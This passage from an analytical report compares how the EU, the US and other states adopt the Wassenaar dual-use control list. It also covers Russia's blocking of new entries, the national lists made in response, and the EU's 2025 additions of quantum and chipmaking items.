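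The next EU update took effect 351 days after the Wassenaar Plenary ended on 4 December 2025. According to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade-software company AEB, the European Commission announced the new list on 14 September 2026 and published it on 19 November, and it took effect the next day. The Commission had followed a similar timetable for *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2547* (2024), which it adopted on 5 September and which entered into force on 8 November 2024.

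The Parliament and the Council account for only about a fifth of the delay. In both 2025 and 2026, more than nine months passed before they received the text. Drafting alone does not explain this wait. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) shows that Austria had a working document by 26 January 2026, less than eight weeks after the Plenary, and a revised version in April. The Commission's announcement came another five months later. Consulting 27 governments, translating the text into 24 languages and combining the decisions of several regimes in one act probably took up much of that time.

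US timing is less regular. The rule implementing the December 2014 decisions appeared less than six months later, on 21 May 2015, but the rule for the following year's decisions took more than nine months. BIS implemented the December 2018 decisions in separate rules. International Trade Compliance Update reported that a rule of 23 May 2019 adopted only the entries on recently developed technologies not previously on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020) implemented other changes on 11 September 2020, 21 months after the Plenary.

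BIS did something similar for December 2021. It adopted the four section 1758 technologies in August 2022, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) took effect on 24 February 2023. The EU applied each year's decisions in a single act:

| Wassenaar decisions | EU law | US law, first rule | US law, later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2018** | 31 December 2019 | 23 May 2019 | 11 September 2020 |
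| **December 2021** | 12 January 2023 | 15 August 2022 | 24 February 2023 |

In both cases the United States was months ahead of the EU on the technologies it considered urgent and behind on the rest. It was sometimes slower, even on new technologies. Inside Defense reported that a rule applying certain changes from the December 2019 Plenary appeared on 5 October 2020, ten months later.

The effect of a delay depends on the kind of change. If the members have agreed to control a new item, companies in a slow country can keep selling it without a licence, and buyers who read the new Wassenaar list know to order soon. The authorities can then rely only on catch-all controls. If the members have raised a threshold, companies in the slow country must keep applying for licences that their foreign competitors no longer need. BIS's habit of adopting new controls first therefore protects security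 but puts American exporters at some disadvantage.

The EU procedure gives companies more warning, because they can read the adopted text in September and have about two months to reclassify their products. The US rules of September 2020 and February 2023 took effect on the day BIS published them. So a company that sells to both markets may have to change its US licensing immediately, months before or after it changes its European licensing for the same computer.

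### A limit in Europe, a preference in Washington

Suppose one Wassenaar member blocks a control on a new AI chip that the other 41 want. BIS can add the chip to the US list the next day and negotiate with other countries later. Without a Wassenaar decision to copy, the Commission needs some other commitment that satisfies Article 17 before it can add the chip to the EU list. If there is none, each EU country has to decide for itself whether to list the chip, and companies can look for a country that has not listed it.

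One advantage of the EU's approach is that European companies are less likely to lose sales to competitors that need no licence, because other governments have agreed to control most of what is in Annex I. The approach also makes the common list harder to use as a trade weapon, since the Commission cannot add a product simply to put pressure on a rival. These benefits depend on the regimes being able to reach decisions, because otherwise Article 17 ties the EU to an increasingly outdated list.

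The US approach handles deadlock better, but a control that one country adopts alone may achieve little. Foreign suppliers fill the orders that American exporters lose, unless the United States dominates the technology or can control goods made abroad, as it tries to do with its foreign direct product rule. The United States is unusually dominant in advanced AI chips, but a US control on an ordinary sensor or machine tool would have much less effect. The requirement to approach the regimes therefore matters, even though BIS is not bound by the result.

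In practice, the EU and US systems are closer than their legal texts suggest. BIS still copies most Wassenaar decisions, and EU governments have found ways to act when the regime does not. The European Commission must evaluate the whole Regulation between September 2026 and September 2028, and its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* invites companies and others to comment. Amending Article 17 could let the EU add items without relying on a regime, but member states would have to give up some control over a list that affects their national security.

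## How other states adopt the list, and how closely they follow it

Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and Switzerland all take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement and have put its dual-use list into national law. Their laws differ on the grounds for adding an item. Japan and Britain can list a chip that no regime has adopted, because the only legal test is whether exporting it would be dangerous. South Korea had much less freedom to do so until 2024, because its law referred back to the regimes.

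### Five national laws

Article 47 of Japan's *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949) keeps restrictions on exports to a minimum. Under Article 48, exporters need permission from the trade ministry, METI, for goods and destinations that the cabinet has specified because the export would compromise "world peace and international security". The article does not require a regime to have listed the goods first. In 2023 Japan used the Act to control 23 types of chip-making equipment that were on no regime's list, according to Allen and Goldston.

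Japan's control list is a table in the *Cabinet Order on Export Trade Control* (1949), so the cabinet can change it without a vote in parliament. One column lists the goods and another the regions. The last row, number 16, is a catch-all for other goods that may end up in weapons.

The order also contains exemptions that the Wassenaar list lacks. For most dual-use goods, a shipment worth ¥1 million or less needs no permission unless the destination or likely use is of particular concern. For some goods the limit is ¥50,000. Japan can therefore have the same list entry as another member but require permission for fewer shipments.

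Someone who exports listed goods without permission faces up to seven years in prison and a fine of ¥20 million or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher. For goods closely linked to weapons of mass destruction, the maximum is ten years. METI can also ban the offender from exporting for up to three years.

South Korea's legislators gave their government a narrower power. Under Article 19 of the 2016 text of the *Foreign Trade Act*, the trade minister designates "strategic items" in accordance with "the principles of the international export control system", which a presidential decree defines. Allen and Goldston read this as allowing the minister to designate only items on the lists that the four regimes had agreed by consensus. On that reading, the minister could not designate a new AI chip if a single Wassenaar member had blocked its listing.

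The ministry did have other powers. Article 11 allows it to restrict exports for reasons such as securing defence materials or developing science and technology. Article 19 has a catch-all with an unusually concrete list of warning signs, such as a customer who refuses installation and training, or a final recipient that is a transport company. But this catch-all covers only weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, so it does little to stop exports of a chip that would improve an army's drones.

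In January 2024 the Asia Business Daily reported an amendment that also lets the ministry list items under "multilateral export control cooperation equivalent thereto". The change took effect that August. South Korea can now adopt a control that a smaller group of states has agreed on, but the new wording still seems to require some cooperation with others. But Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, describes a July 2024 change to the Act's enforcement decree as a legal basis for unilateral controls, which the government had not yet used. A decree normally cannot give a minister more power than the Act behind it, so a unilateral control might be open to challenge.

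Most Korean updates still follow the regimes. In February 2025 the ministry added 21 items, including quantum computers and 3D-printing technology. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry acted on "discussions" within the regimes, a looser basis than a decision. The law firm BKL (2026) described another update, which the ministry proposed in July 2026 and expected to take effect on 1 September.

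Canada's Export and Import Permits Act lets the cabinet control exports for several reasons. One is to implement an "intergovernmental arrangement or commitment", wording that suits Wassenaar because it does not require a treaty. Another is to keep goods of strategic value from destinations where their use might harm Canada's security. The cabinet can use this second reason to control an item that no regime has listed.

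The British parliament passed the Export Control Act 2002 after an inquiry into exports to Iraq criticised the previous law, which dated from 1939. The Act lets ministers control goods and technology that could have certain harmful consequences, including damage to national security, regional instability and terrorism. Ministers can also impose controls to meet Britain's international obligations. Wassenaar creates no legal obligations, so the first power is the more natural basis for adopting its list. Ministers can also use that power to control items that aren't on the list. Britain kept the EU's dual-use list when it left the Union and now amends its own version, while Northern Ireland still applies the EU regulation.

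Switzerland's Goods Control Act of 1996 addresses the regimes' informal status most openly. It covers goods subject to international agreements, and it also lets the Federal Council, the Swiss government, cover goods subject to international control measures that are not legally binding. The second provision gives the government a clear legal basis for implementing political commitments. It arguably also covers controls that several countries have coordinated outside a regime, though a control that Switzerland alone wanted would fit less easily.

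| | Main test for listing an item | Can the government list an item that no regime has adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | World peace and international security | Yes |
| **South Korea** | Regime principles or, since 2024, equivalent cooperation | Yes, at least if other states cooperate |
| **Canada** | Canada's security, or an intergovernmental arrangement | Yes |
| **Britain** | Harmful consequences set out in the Act | Yes |
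| **Switzerland** | International agreements and non-binding control measures | Probably, if other states have coordinated it |

All five governments have some way to act during a deadlock in Vienna. Whether they use it depends mostly on politics. South Korea, for instance, feared Chinese retaliation and depended heavily on exports. Allen and Goldston noted that by March 2025 it had still not joined Japan and the Netherlands in restricting advanced chip-making equipment outside the regimes.

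### Why states outside the Arrangement copy the list

Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have no vote on the Wassenaar list, yet companies in all three need licences for items on it.

Taiwan controls "strategic high-tech commodities" under Article 13 of its 1993 Foreign Trade Act. Allen and Goldston count five control lists. Three apply to particular destinations (Russia and Belarus, North Korea, and Iran). The other two, a general dual-use list and a military list, follow the EU's. The EU's dual-use list is a convenient model because it already combines the four regimes' lists. A government that copies it closely also adopts the EU's own additions, so it can end up with more controls than Wassenaar requires.

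Taiwan has also added its own controls. It treats China as a restricted destination for only 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, and it keeps a list of restricted companies and people.

Singapore's main export control law is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in force since 2003. The government lists the controlled items in an order under the Act, drawing on the Wassenaar and EU lists. The Act also covers goods that only pass through Singapore. The port handles so much cargo bound for other countries that a control limited to Singapore's own products would miss most of the electronics trade that worries foreign governments.

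Israel splits licensing for the same list between two ministries, depending on the customer. The economy ministry licenses exports of dual-use items, such as listed processors, to civilian customers under a 2006 order that adopts the Wassenaar list. The defence ministry licenses exports of these items to military customers under the Defense Export Control Law of 2007.

These governments copy the list partly because it saves them work. A small licensing office would struggle to write its own list of more than 1,000 technical entries. Foreign companies also know the entries already, so they can trade more easily with a country that uses the list.

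Access to foreign technology is probably a stronger motive. Taiwan's chip factories need machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, which license their export. Officials there will approve sales more readily if they trust Taiwan to control what happens to the technology afterwards. Taiwan also has an obvious reason to keep military technology from China.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 only partly explains why Singapore, Israel and Taiwan adopt the list. The resolution binds Singapore and Israel but concerns only weapons of mass destruction, and Taiwan is not a UN member.

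Some governments copy the list because they want to join the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose membership criteria include whether an applicant already uses the lists as a reference for its national controls. India added the Wassenaar items to its own list in 2017 and became a member that December.

Membership can also make trade easier. Until 2019, South Korea divided export destinations into two groups, with simpler licensing for countries that belonged to all four regimes but not for those that had only copied the lists.

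Non-members also do not receive the confidential notices about refused licences, though they can read each new list once the Arrangement publishes it. A Singaporean official may apply the same entry as a German official without knowing that Germany has just refused the customer a licence.

### China's controls

China has been a target of export controls, an applicant to the regimes and, more recently, a frequent user of controls against others. China Knowledge Network (2026) traces international controls from Cold War restrictions on Communist countries, including China, to efforts against proliferation and then to their present use in economic conflict. Huang (2012) recounts in *Bridging the gap* that China's own controls on sensitive technology were weak in the early 1980s. The government began to tighten them in the mid-to-late 1990s.

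China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It became less interested in joining Wassenaar and the other two regimes as its applications stalled, according to Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI.

China has nevertheless moved towards the regimes' lists. Its Export Control Law of 2020 created a single framework for dual-use, military and nuclear exports. Regulations adopted in 2024 merged separate rules on nuclear, missile and biological items, some of them more than 20 years old. In an April 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su found that these reforms had made China's lists more detailed and brought them closer to those of Wassenaar and the other regimes.

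But the law also serves purposes that the regimes do not share. Its catch-all provision lets the government require a licence for an unlisted item if the end use might endanger China's "national security or national interests", terms the law barely defines. Most Wassenaar members' catch-all controls cover weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.

Since 2023 China has also controlled a growing number of critical materials and the technology for processing them. Some regime lists include a few such materials, but only above a certain purity or with other specific properties. Maletta and Su found that China's controls go beyond those limits and cover materials that most governments do not consider dual-use. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some chips and optical equipment.

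China has expanded its controls on individual customers even faster. It put more than 50 entities on its "unreliable entity list" in 2025, compared with four in 2024. In early 2026 it banned all dual-use exports to military users in Japan, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. It also placed 20 Japanese entities on its control list and another 20 on a watch list.

Some of these rules apply outside China. A product assembled abroad must comply with Chinese law if it contains controlled Chinese components, according to the University of Cologne's *China's export control of dual-use items* (2026). For years China criticised the United States for claiming similar powers. In October 2025 China extended such rules to certain critical materials, but it soon suspended the extension for a year after the two countries' presidents reached an agreement.

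Chinese companies also need their government's approval before they cooperate with inspections by foreign governments. Dutch or American officials therefore depend on Beijing's permission to check whether a listed computer is still in a Chinese laboratory, a check that Wassenaar's guidance suggests for the most sensitive items.

In a 2025 survey that Maletta and Su cite, European importers complained of long waits and unclear procedures under China's new licensing. Some also objected to the information China demanded, which could include photographs of their production lines. In some cases the licence requirement amounted to a ban.

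China thus treats the regime lists as a minimum. So does the United States, and Wassenaar allows its members to control more than its list covers. China's use of its additional controls is a better reason for criticism. Bromley and Maletta point out that it has imposed some of them suddenly, and withdrawn some just as quickly, without a clear technical justification. They similarly criticize the United States for using controls to win concessions in trade talks.

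### The objection to supplier clubs

China accepts export controls in principle. The State Council Information Office's *China's Export Controls* (2021) calls them a standard international practice. But China objects to who decides on them and for what purpose, and many developing countries share at least part of that objection. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, has repeatedly complained that trade restrictions keep its members from technology they are entitled to use peacefully.

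The argument relies on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which all forbid or limit certain weapons but recognise that states may use the same science for peaceful purposes. States that gave up the weapons expected access to the technology in return. Critics say a few dozen suppliers then met privately and decided which goods to restrict. The buyers had no vote and have nowhere to appeal if a supplier refuses a licence.

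In 2021, 2022 and 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolutions that China had submitted and co-sponsored, titled "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". They describe "undue restrictions" on peaceful trade as an infringement of states' rights, especially those of developing countries. Like the Wassenaar list, the resolutions are not binding, but unlike the list, they have no national laws to give them force.

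The campaign has also become milder. China's 2022 statements left open the possibility of alternatives to the regimes. The 2024 resolution calls on states only to work on "guiding principles as appropriate", Maletta and Su reported.

The regimes and their members reply that requiring a licence for an export is not the same as refusing it. Wassenaar's founding document says that the Arrangement will not impede genuine civilian trade, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group argues that its guidelines help peaceful trade because suppliers can sell with more confidence. Members also point out that the treaties limit peaceful use. The non-proliferation treaty, for example, recognises a right to nuclear energy only when its use is consistent with the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons. The regimes are also open to new members, at least formally, and they publish their lists so that anyone can see what needs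 a licence.

This is a good answer to the claim that controls are illegitimate in themselves, but a weaker one to the complaint about representation. China has been waiting for admission to Wassenaar for about two decades, and any one member can block an applicant. Publishing a list also doesn't give buyers any influence over it.

The critics' legal case is weak for computing hardware. The three treaties protect peaceful nuclear, biological and chemical activities but contain no general right to buy fast processors, although a country could invoke them if it needed a computer for reactor safety or vaccine research. The critics' practical case is fairly strong, because most buyers of advanced chips are civilian companies. A control meant for a few military users therefore affects far more ordinary customers than a control on, say, equipment for enriching uranium.

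China is a poor advocate for this cause because it condemns the abuse of export controls at the United Nations while requiring licences for materials that few others consider dual-use. That inconsistency does not refute the complaint, and a developing country with no such controls can make it without hypocrisy.

### Whether the list changes what governments do

The list clearly affects the content of national laws. The EU and US limits for computers are both 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS, and officials in Brussels and Washington are very unlikely to have arrived at that number independently. In South Korea, legislators had to amend the Foreign Trade Act before the ministry had clear authority to list items on the basis of cooperation outside the regimes, so the regimes' decisions had been limiting Korean law. These examples are much weaker evidence of whether governments use the controls to refuse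 the same sales.

A Wassenaar member can require licences for the equipment on the list and still grant them. *Export Controls*, published in April 2002 by the US Congress's audit body, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), found that China had narrowed its lag behind the United States in chip manufacturing from seven to ten years in 1986 to two years or less. Wassenaar had not prevented China from buying the necessary equipment, because the United States was the only member that considered such purchases a cause for concern.

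The finding concerns one country and one industry, and the auditors could not observe what China would have bought without any list. But it is unusually relevant because it involves chip-making equipment and shows the step at which the common control failed.

*Nonproliferation* (October 2002), by the same office, examined all four regimes and concluded that they often lacked basic information about when and how their members applied agreed controls. Even the United States, the most active member, had failed to report 27 licences it refused between 1996 and 2002 for items on the Australia Group's list. Without those reports, its partners could not reliably avoid approving exports that it had refused. Both reviews are more than 20 years old, and reporting may have improved since.

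Japan and South Korea both belong to all four regimes and work from the same lists. After Japan tightened its licensing of chemicals for South Korean chipmakers in July 2019, South Korea moved Japan to a new, stricter group of destinations, effective 18 September. According to the Korean announcement that August, which CISTEC translated into Japanese, an application to export to Japan would need five documents instead of three, and officials could take 15 days to process it instead of five.

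The Korean trade minister justified the new group by citing countries whose controls departed from the regimes' basic principles, much as Japan had cited international guidelines. The two governments had made trade with each other harder without changing any technical parameters.

Japan's stricter licensing also had less effect than its text suggests. Allen and Goldston cite a 2023 World Bank analysis that found Japanese companies had moved production of the controlled chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because goods made in South Korea did not need a Japanese export licence.

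A government can adopt the right list and a strict licensing policy and still fail to enforce them. Japan belonged to CoCom when Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers, in clear breach of the committee's rules. US intelligence discovered the sales in 1987. Under pressure from the United States and other allies, Japan then made major changes to its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and supported the creation of CISTEC to help exporters comply.

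Taiwan has had similar trouble with people rather than machines. A 2024 report by DSET, a research institute funded by the Taiwanese government, described Taiwanese engineers who worked remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain. Bitmain used their help, and Taiwanese manufacturing and packaging, to design and build controlled AI chips without moving any of the engineers to China. A list of goods is poorly suited to preventing this kind of arrangement, even if a government copies the list faithfully.

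Cross-country indices try to measure such differences more systematically. The Peddling Peril Index, produced by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, scores 200 countries and territories on their international commitments, legislation, ability to monitor trade, measures against proliferation financing, and enforcement. This is more useful than counting which countries have adopted a list, because a country can do well on legislation and badly on enforcement. But the total score includes international commitments, so any correlation between commitments and total scores would partly reflect how the index is constructed.

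Even an accurate measure of enforcement would not show whether Wassenaar membership improves a country's controls. Members probably have better controls than most other countries, but they are also richer on average, and many had worked within CoCom for decades. Political scientists have met the same problem with treaties. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments tended to comply with it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein found that most of this apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for governments already inclined to comply being more likely to accept the rule.

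Screening is likely to be at least as important in Wassenaar, because members review an applicant's controls before admitting it. A statistical test would be difficult because only nine states have joined since the founding. Five of them were already in the EU when they joined and had to apply the list anyway, and Croatia was preparing to enter the EU. India's case suggests that the prospect of membership can lead a government to change its list, but it cannot show how India would have licensed the same goods if it had stayed outside.

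The evidence is fairly strong that Wassenaar shapes the wording of national controls, but it supports only a modest claim about how governments apply them. Governments inside and outside the Arrangement describe many controlled items in the same words because they took the wording from the Wassenaar list. They refuse the same customers only when they also agree on the danger, and the 2002 findings on China suggest that for a long time they did not agree about chip technology.

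## What states did when Russia blocked new entries

Russia stayed in the Wassenaar Arrangement after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and it has since used the consensus rule to keep several important technologies off its control list. Other members responded by controlling the same items under their own laws, at first country by country. In November 2025, the EU added the items to Annex I, together with an entry for AI chips.

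### What Russia blocked, and how outsiders know

Members keep their negotiations secret, so no public record shows who objected to which proposal. Even the European Commission was cautious at first, describing Russia in its *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) only as "reported" to be blocking controls on emerging technologies. The paper cited Senate testimony by Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, although 26 EU governments had seats in the talks.

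By September 2025 the European Commission was itself attributing the small number of list changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour after its attack on Ukraine, in the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

According to Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI, the Wassenaar members have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. The members have also discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which governments and the EU later adopted outside the regime. The semiconductor controls cover the machines that make advanced chips and some of the chips themselves.

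The numbering of the EU list also suggests that delegates drafted the EU's additions for the Wassenaar list. In the European Commission's 2025 text, the Wassenaar entries for general-purpose chips end at 3A001.a.14, and the EU's additions start at 3A501.a.15. For electronic assemblies, the Wassenaar entries end at 3A002.h and the EU's start at 3A502.i. For computers, they end at 4A005 and the EU's start at 4A506. Changing the 5 after the capital letter to a 0 would give nearly every addition the next free number on the Wassenaar list. However, an official in Brussels could also have continued the sequence for convenience.

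Russia is probably not responsible for every missing item. The White Paper blamed "certain members, in particular Russia", which suggests that at least one other state had also objected. Many proposals also fail for ordinary reasons. In 2019, before the invasion, members agreed on only about half of the proposals. A government that dislikes a proposal can also now stay quiet and let Russia take the blame.

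Russia has not blocked every change. Members agreed a few new controls in December 2024, including one on sub-orbital spacecraft, and removed some old items in 2025. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) therefore overstates Russia's obstruction when it claims that Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions since the invasion. For 2025, SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports small updates to the regimes' lists and progress in technical discussions.

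So members can still correct old entries, loosen some of them and occasionally add a narrow new one. They have had much more trouble agreeing on controls for technologies in which Western countries and Japan lead. In December 2021, less than three months before the invasion, they could still agree to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the advanced type used in the newest chips. The EU list also covers the technology for producing these transistors, but that entry did not come from the regime.

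Russia's motives can be guessed at but are hard to prove. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that Russia values its membership partly because it can keep the Arrangement from being directed against it. Since 2022, most other members have been restricting exports to Russia through sanctions, so Russia has little reason to help them improve the control lists.

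### Parallel national lists

Governments that wanted the blocked controls could adopt them at home. Japan, Spain and the Netherlands did so in 2023, and many others followed in 2024. The White Paper and CSIS give these dates, some of which refer to the adoption of a measure and others to its publication or entry into force:

| Date | State | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Japan | Chipmaking equipment |
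| 31 May 2023 | Spain | Quantum computing, additive manufacturing |
| 23 June 2023 | Netherlands | Chipmaking equipment |
| 2 February 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March 2024 | Britain | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July 2024 | Italy | Quantum computing, semiconductors |
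| 6 September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, gate-all-around technology, additive manufacturing |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | More chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October 2024 | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

Spain also tightened its rules in August 2024, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* also names Germany, Finland and Sweden as countries with such lists. The same few subjects recur across the controls, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan acted within three days of one another. It is unlikely that eleven or more governments independently chose to control quantum computers and chipmaking equipment in the same 18 months.

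Not every national list from this period fits the pattern. In June 2023 Lithuania banned exports of goods under a long series of customs codes, including aircraft engines and measuring devices, to weaken states waging war on Ukraine. The ban resembles a sanction and had little to do with the entries drafted in Vienna.

Some governments explained their national controls openly. According to CSIS, Japan wanted to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement", and Norway stressed that a control works only if as many countries as possible introduce it, because buyers will otherwise go around it. Buyers' ability to do this is the main weakness of national lists. For example, a company in France might need a licence for a machine that a competitor in a country without a list could sell freely.

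Inside the EU the problem was worse because goods move freely between member states. Governments could adopt another member state's entries, but the White Paper found that this worked poorly. A country did not have to consult anyone before adopting a list. It would learn if another member state refused an export on the basis of that list, but not if that state ignored the list or approved the sale. Most governments applied or planned to apply other member states' entries through private notices to individual exporters, so companies had no public rule to consult. Some governments had no legal basis for publishing such controls.

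The Commission also complained that it would have to defend a Spanish or Dutch control on behalf of the EU if China challenged the control at the World Trade Organization, even if the Commission had first heard of it after the country adopted it.

### How the US exception rewards alignment

The US rule of 6 September 2024 added an incentive for other countries to adopt equivalent controls. It requires licences for certain emerging technologies even when an American company exports them to an ally, but a licence exception waives this requirement for countries that have put equivalent controls on the same technology. CSIS counted 24 technologies and 11 eligible countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia), though not every country qualified for every technology.

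Suppose country A has adopted the American control on quantum computers but not the one on a type of etching machine. A US company can send A a listed quantum computer without applying for a licence, but it has to apply and wait before sending the etching machine. If A then adopts the etching machine control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add the machine to A's entry, and the company no longer has to apply.

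BIS has a security reason for this distinction. A buyer in country A might resell the machine to a customer that the United States would refuse. If A requires its own licence for that export, its officials will examine the resale. Otherwise, the first American licence may be the best opportunity to stop the resale.

The exception is more practical than the Wassenaar procedure because no other government can block it. BIS can recognise one country for one technology without waiting for the other 41 Wassenaar members to agree. Countries can also join gradually, starting with the controls that cost their companies least.

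But the reward is modest, because close allies would probably have received most of the licences anyway. They gain time and certainty more than access, and a country that buys few of the 24 technologies from American companies gains very little. BIS decides what counts as equivalent, and participating governments have no vote, whereas in Vienna each of them can refuse a text it dislikes. CSIS adds that the United States may go back to applying its own law to goods abroad if partners do not adopt matching controls, so governments align partly to avoid that.

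It is also hard to tell how many countries adopted controls because of the exception. Most of the 11 had adopted or announced theirs before it existed. South Korea, which was not among them at first, added quantum computers and 3D-printing technology to its list in February 2025, five months after the US rule. But it had changed its law to allow such additions before BIS published the rule, so the exception may not have prompted them. The exception probably did more to keep existing controls consistent than to create new ones.

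The 24 technologies do not appear to include AI chips. CSIS says the rule covers quantum computing, semiconductor equipment, gate-all-around technology and additive manufacturing. The United States already controlled AI chips under a separate entry with different conditions.

### From national lists to Annex I

In its 2024 White Paper, the Commission described two ways to add the blocked items to the EU's common list, Annex I. It could propose a law, which the European Parliament and the Council would both have to pass. Or it could use its existing power to update the list by delegated act, if the member states confirmed that they had made international commitments to control the items.

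Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported that EU ministers supported the aim in May 2024 but wanted "further analysis" of an act that would temporarily introduce new items. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, wanted to move towards "one set of uniform EU controls".

Industry mostly wanted the same thing, because companies disliked having to check several national lists. VDMA, a European association of more than 3,600 engineering companies, called on Wassenaar members to implement the proposals they had discussed, whatever Russia did. CSIS reported that some Swedish industry groups went further and asked for a separate EU regime.

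The Commission eventually chose the delegated act. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed it that they had all accepted "further commitments in order to control additional items". It sent the relevant documents to the Parliament and the Council 13 days later, on 5 June, and consulted national officials a week after that. The texts must have been largely finished before May, because 13 days is too short to draft technical entries on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. The Commission adopted the new Annex I on 8 September, and the list took effect on 15 November, 176 days after the member states' notice.

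According to Hogan Lovells, this was the first EU update to include emerging technologies that the regimes had not agreed to control. Maroš Šefčovič, Dombrovskis's successor as trade commissioner, called it a significant shift away from the EU's traditional reliance on international consensus.

The new method avoids Russia's veto but may give each EU government one of its own. In an ordinary update, the Commission copies what the regimes have decided, and no single EU government can stop it. For the additional items, the Commission relied on a statement that all 27 governments had accepted the commitments. If the Commission considers unanimity necessary, any government can keep an item off the common list by declining to make the commitment.

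### Does a shared commitment satisfy Article 17?

Article 17 allows the Commission to amend Annex I in line with commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the regimes. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission interprets this to include commitments that member states have made as Wassenaar members on items the regime has not yet added to its list.

The wording of Article 17 supports this interpretation, because it refers to what member states have accepted and does not mention decisions that a regime has adopted. If 26 EU governments tell their partners in Vienna that they will control a certain quantum computer, and Russia then blocks the entry, the 26 have still made a promise as members. Wassenaar's founding document does not prevent them from controlling more than the list contains. Annex I is also meant to give all EU exporters the same rules, which differing national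 lists cannot do.

The opposing argument relies on the same phrase, "as members". Wassenaar members accept commitments by consensus, so if one member blocks a promise, the others have arguably not accepted it "as members". If such promises counted, the limit in Article 17 would mean very little, because the 27 governments could agree among themselves to control any product, report their agreement to the Commission, and have the product added to Annex I without a vote in the Parliament. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may change only non-essential parts of a law, and a decision to control a whole new class of goods looks fairly essential.

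The Commission also weakened its own case in the White Paper by writing that, apart from very limited areas, the EU lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform controls independently of what the regimes adopt. *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (WorldECR, 2025), an article on a European Parliament research briefing, repeats this concession alongside the view of many experts that the EU was consolidating its powers. The concession can be reconciled with the White Paper's description of the delegated act as a possible route if governments first made international commitments, but the argument then depends entirely on those commitments being genuine.

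The published text gives little help on that point. Recital 3 of the 2025 regulation, which explains the additions, states that governments accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". It does not identify the document that contains the commitments or the states that received them. It also attributes them to all EU member states, although Cyprus is not in the Arrangement and cannot have promised anything as a member. The other 26 are probably enough, as they are for ordinary Wassenaar updates.

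The critics are right that the reasoning is circular if the governments made these promises only to each other and the Commission. But they more likely made them to the United States, Japan, Britain and other Wassenaar members, which would give the Commission a good case. Several of those countries had adopted matching controls before May 2025, and the US exception gave European governments a reason to promise the same. The Commission's interpretation is defensible, though it fits the wording of Article 17 better than the purpose of limiting the Commission's power.

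Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected within the two months allowed. That shows political acceptance, but it cannot give the European Commission a power that Article 17 does not. In July 2026 the Commission openly included the additional Wassenaar commitments when it reported on how it had used its Article 17 power.

A company that needs a licence for one of the new items could still challenge the entry in a national court, which could ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the entry is valid. If the EU court struck it down, governments would have to rely on their national lists again, which they have started to cut back. The Netherlands published changes to its national measures on 24 November 2025 and backdated them to 15 November, when the EU list took effect. Hogan Lovells expected other countries to amend or repeal overlapping controls too. A successful challenge a few years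 from now could leave a gap in controls that did not exist in 2024.

### What the 500-series entries cover

The entries that the EU added outside the regimes are called the 500 series, after their numbers. Several cover computing hardware or the means of making it.

Entry 4A506 covers quantum computers, which store information in qubits and can solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers. Licensing depends on both the number of qubits and the error rate, because a machine with few qubits can be more useful than a larger one that makes many mistakes. A computer with 34 to 99 working qubits needs a licence only if its basic two-qubit operation goes wrong at most once in 10,000 times. With 1,100 to 1,999 qubits, the limit is six errors in 1,000. A computer with 2,000 or more needs a licence whatever its error rate. Other entries cover equipment that quantum computers need, including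 powerful cooling systems and chips that work at or below 4.5 kelvin, close to absolute zero.

Entry 3B501 covers chipmaking equipment, and its treatment of lithography shows how much a single number in a formula can matter. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Wassenaar list covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, and it calculates the smallest feature like this:

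Smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

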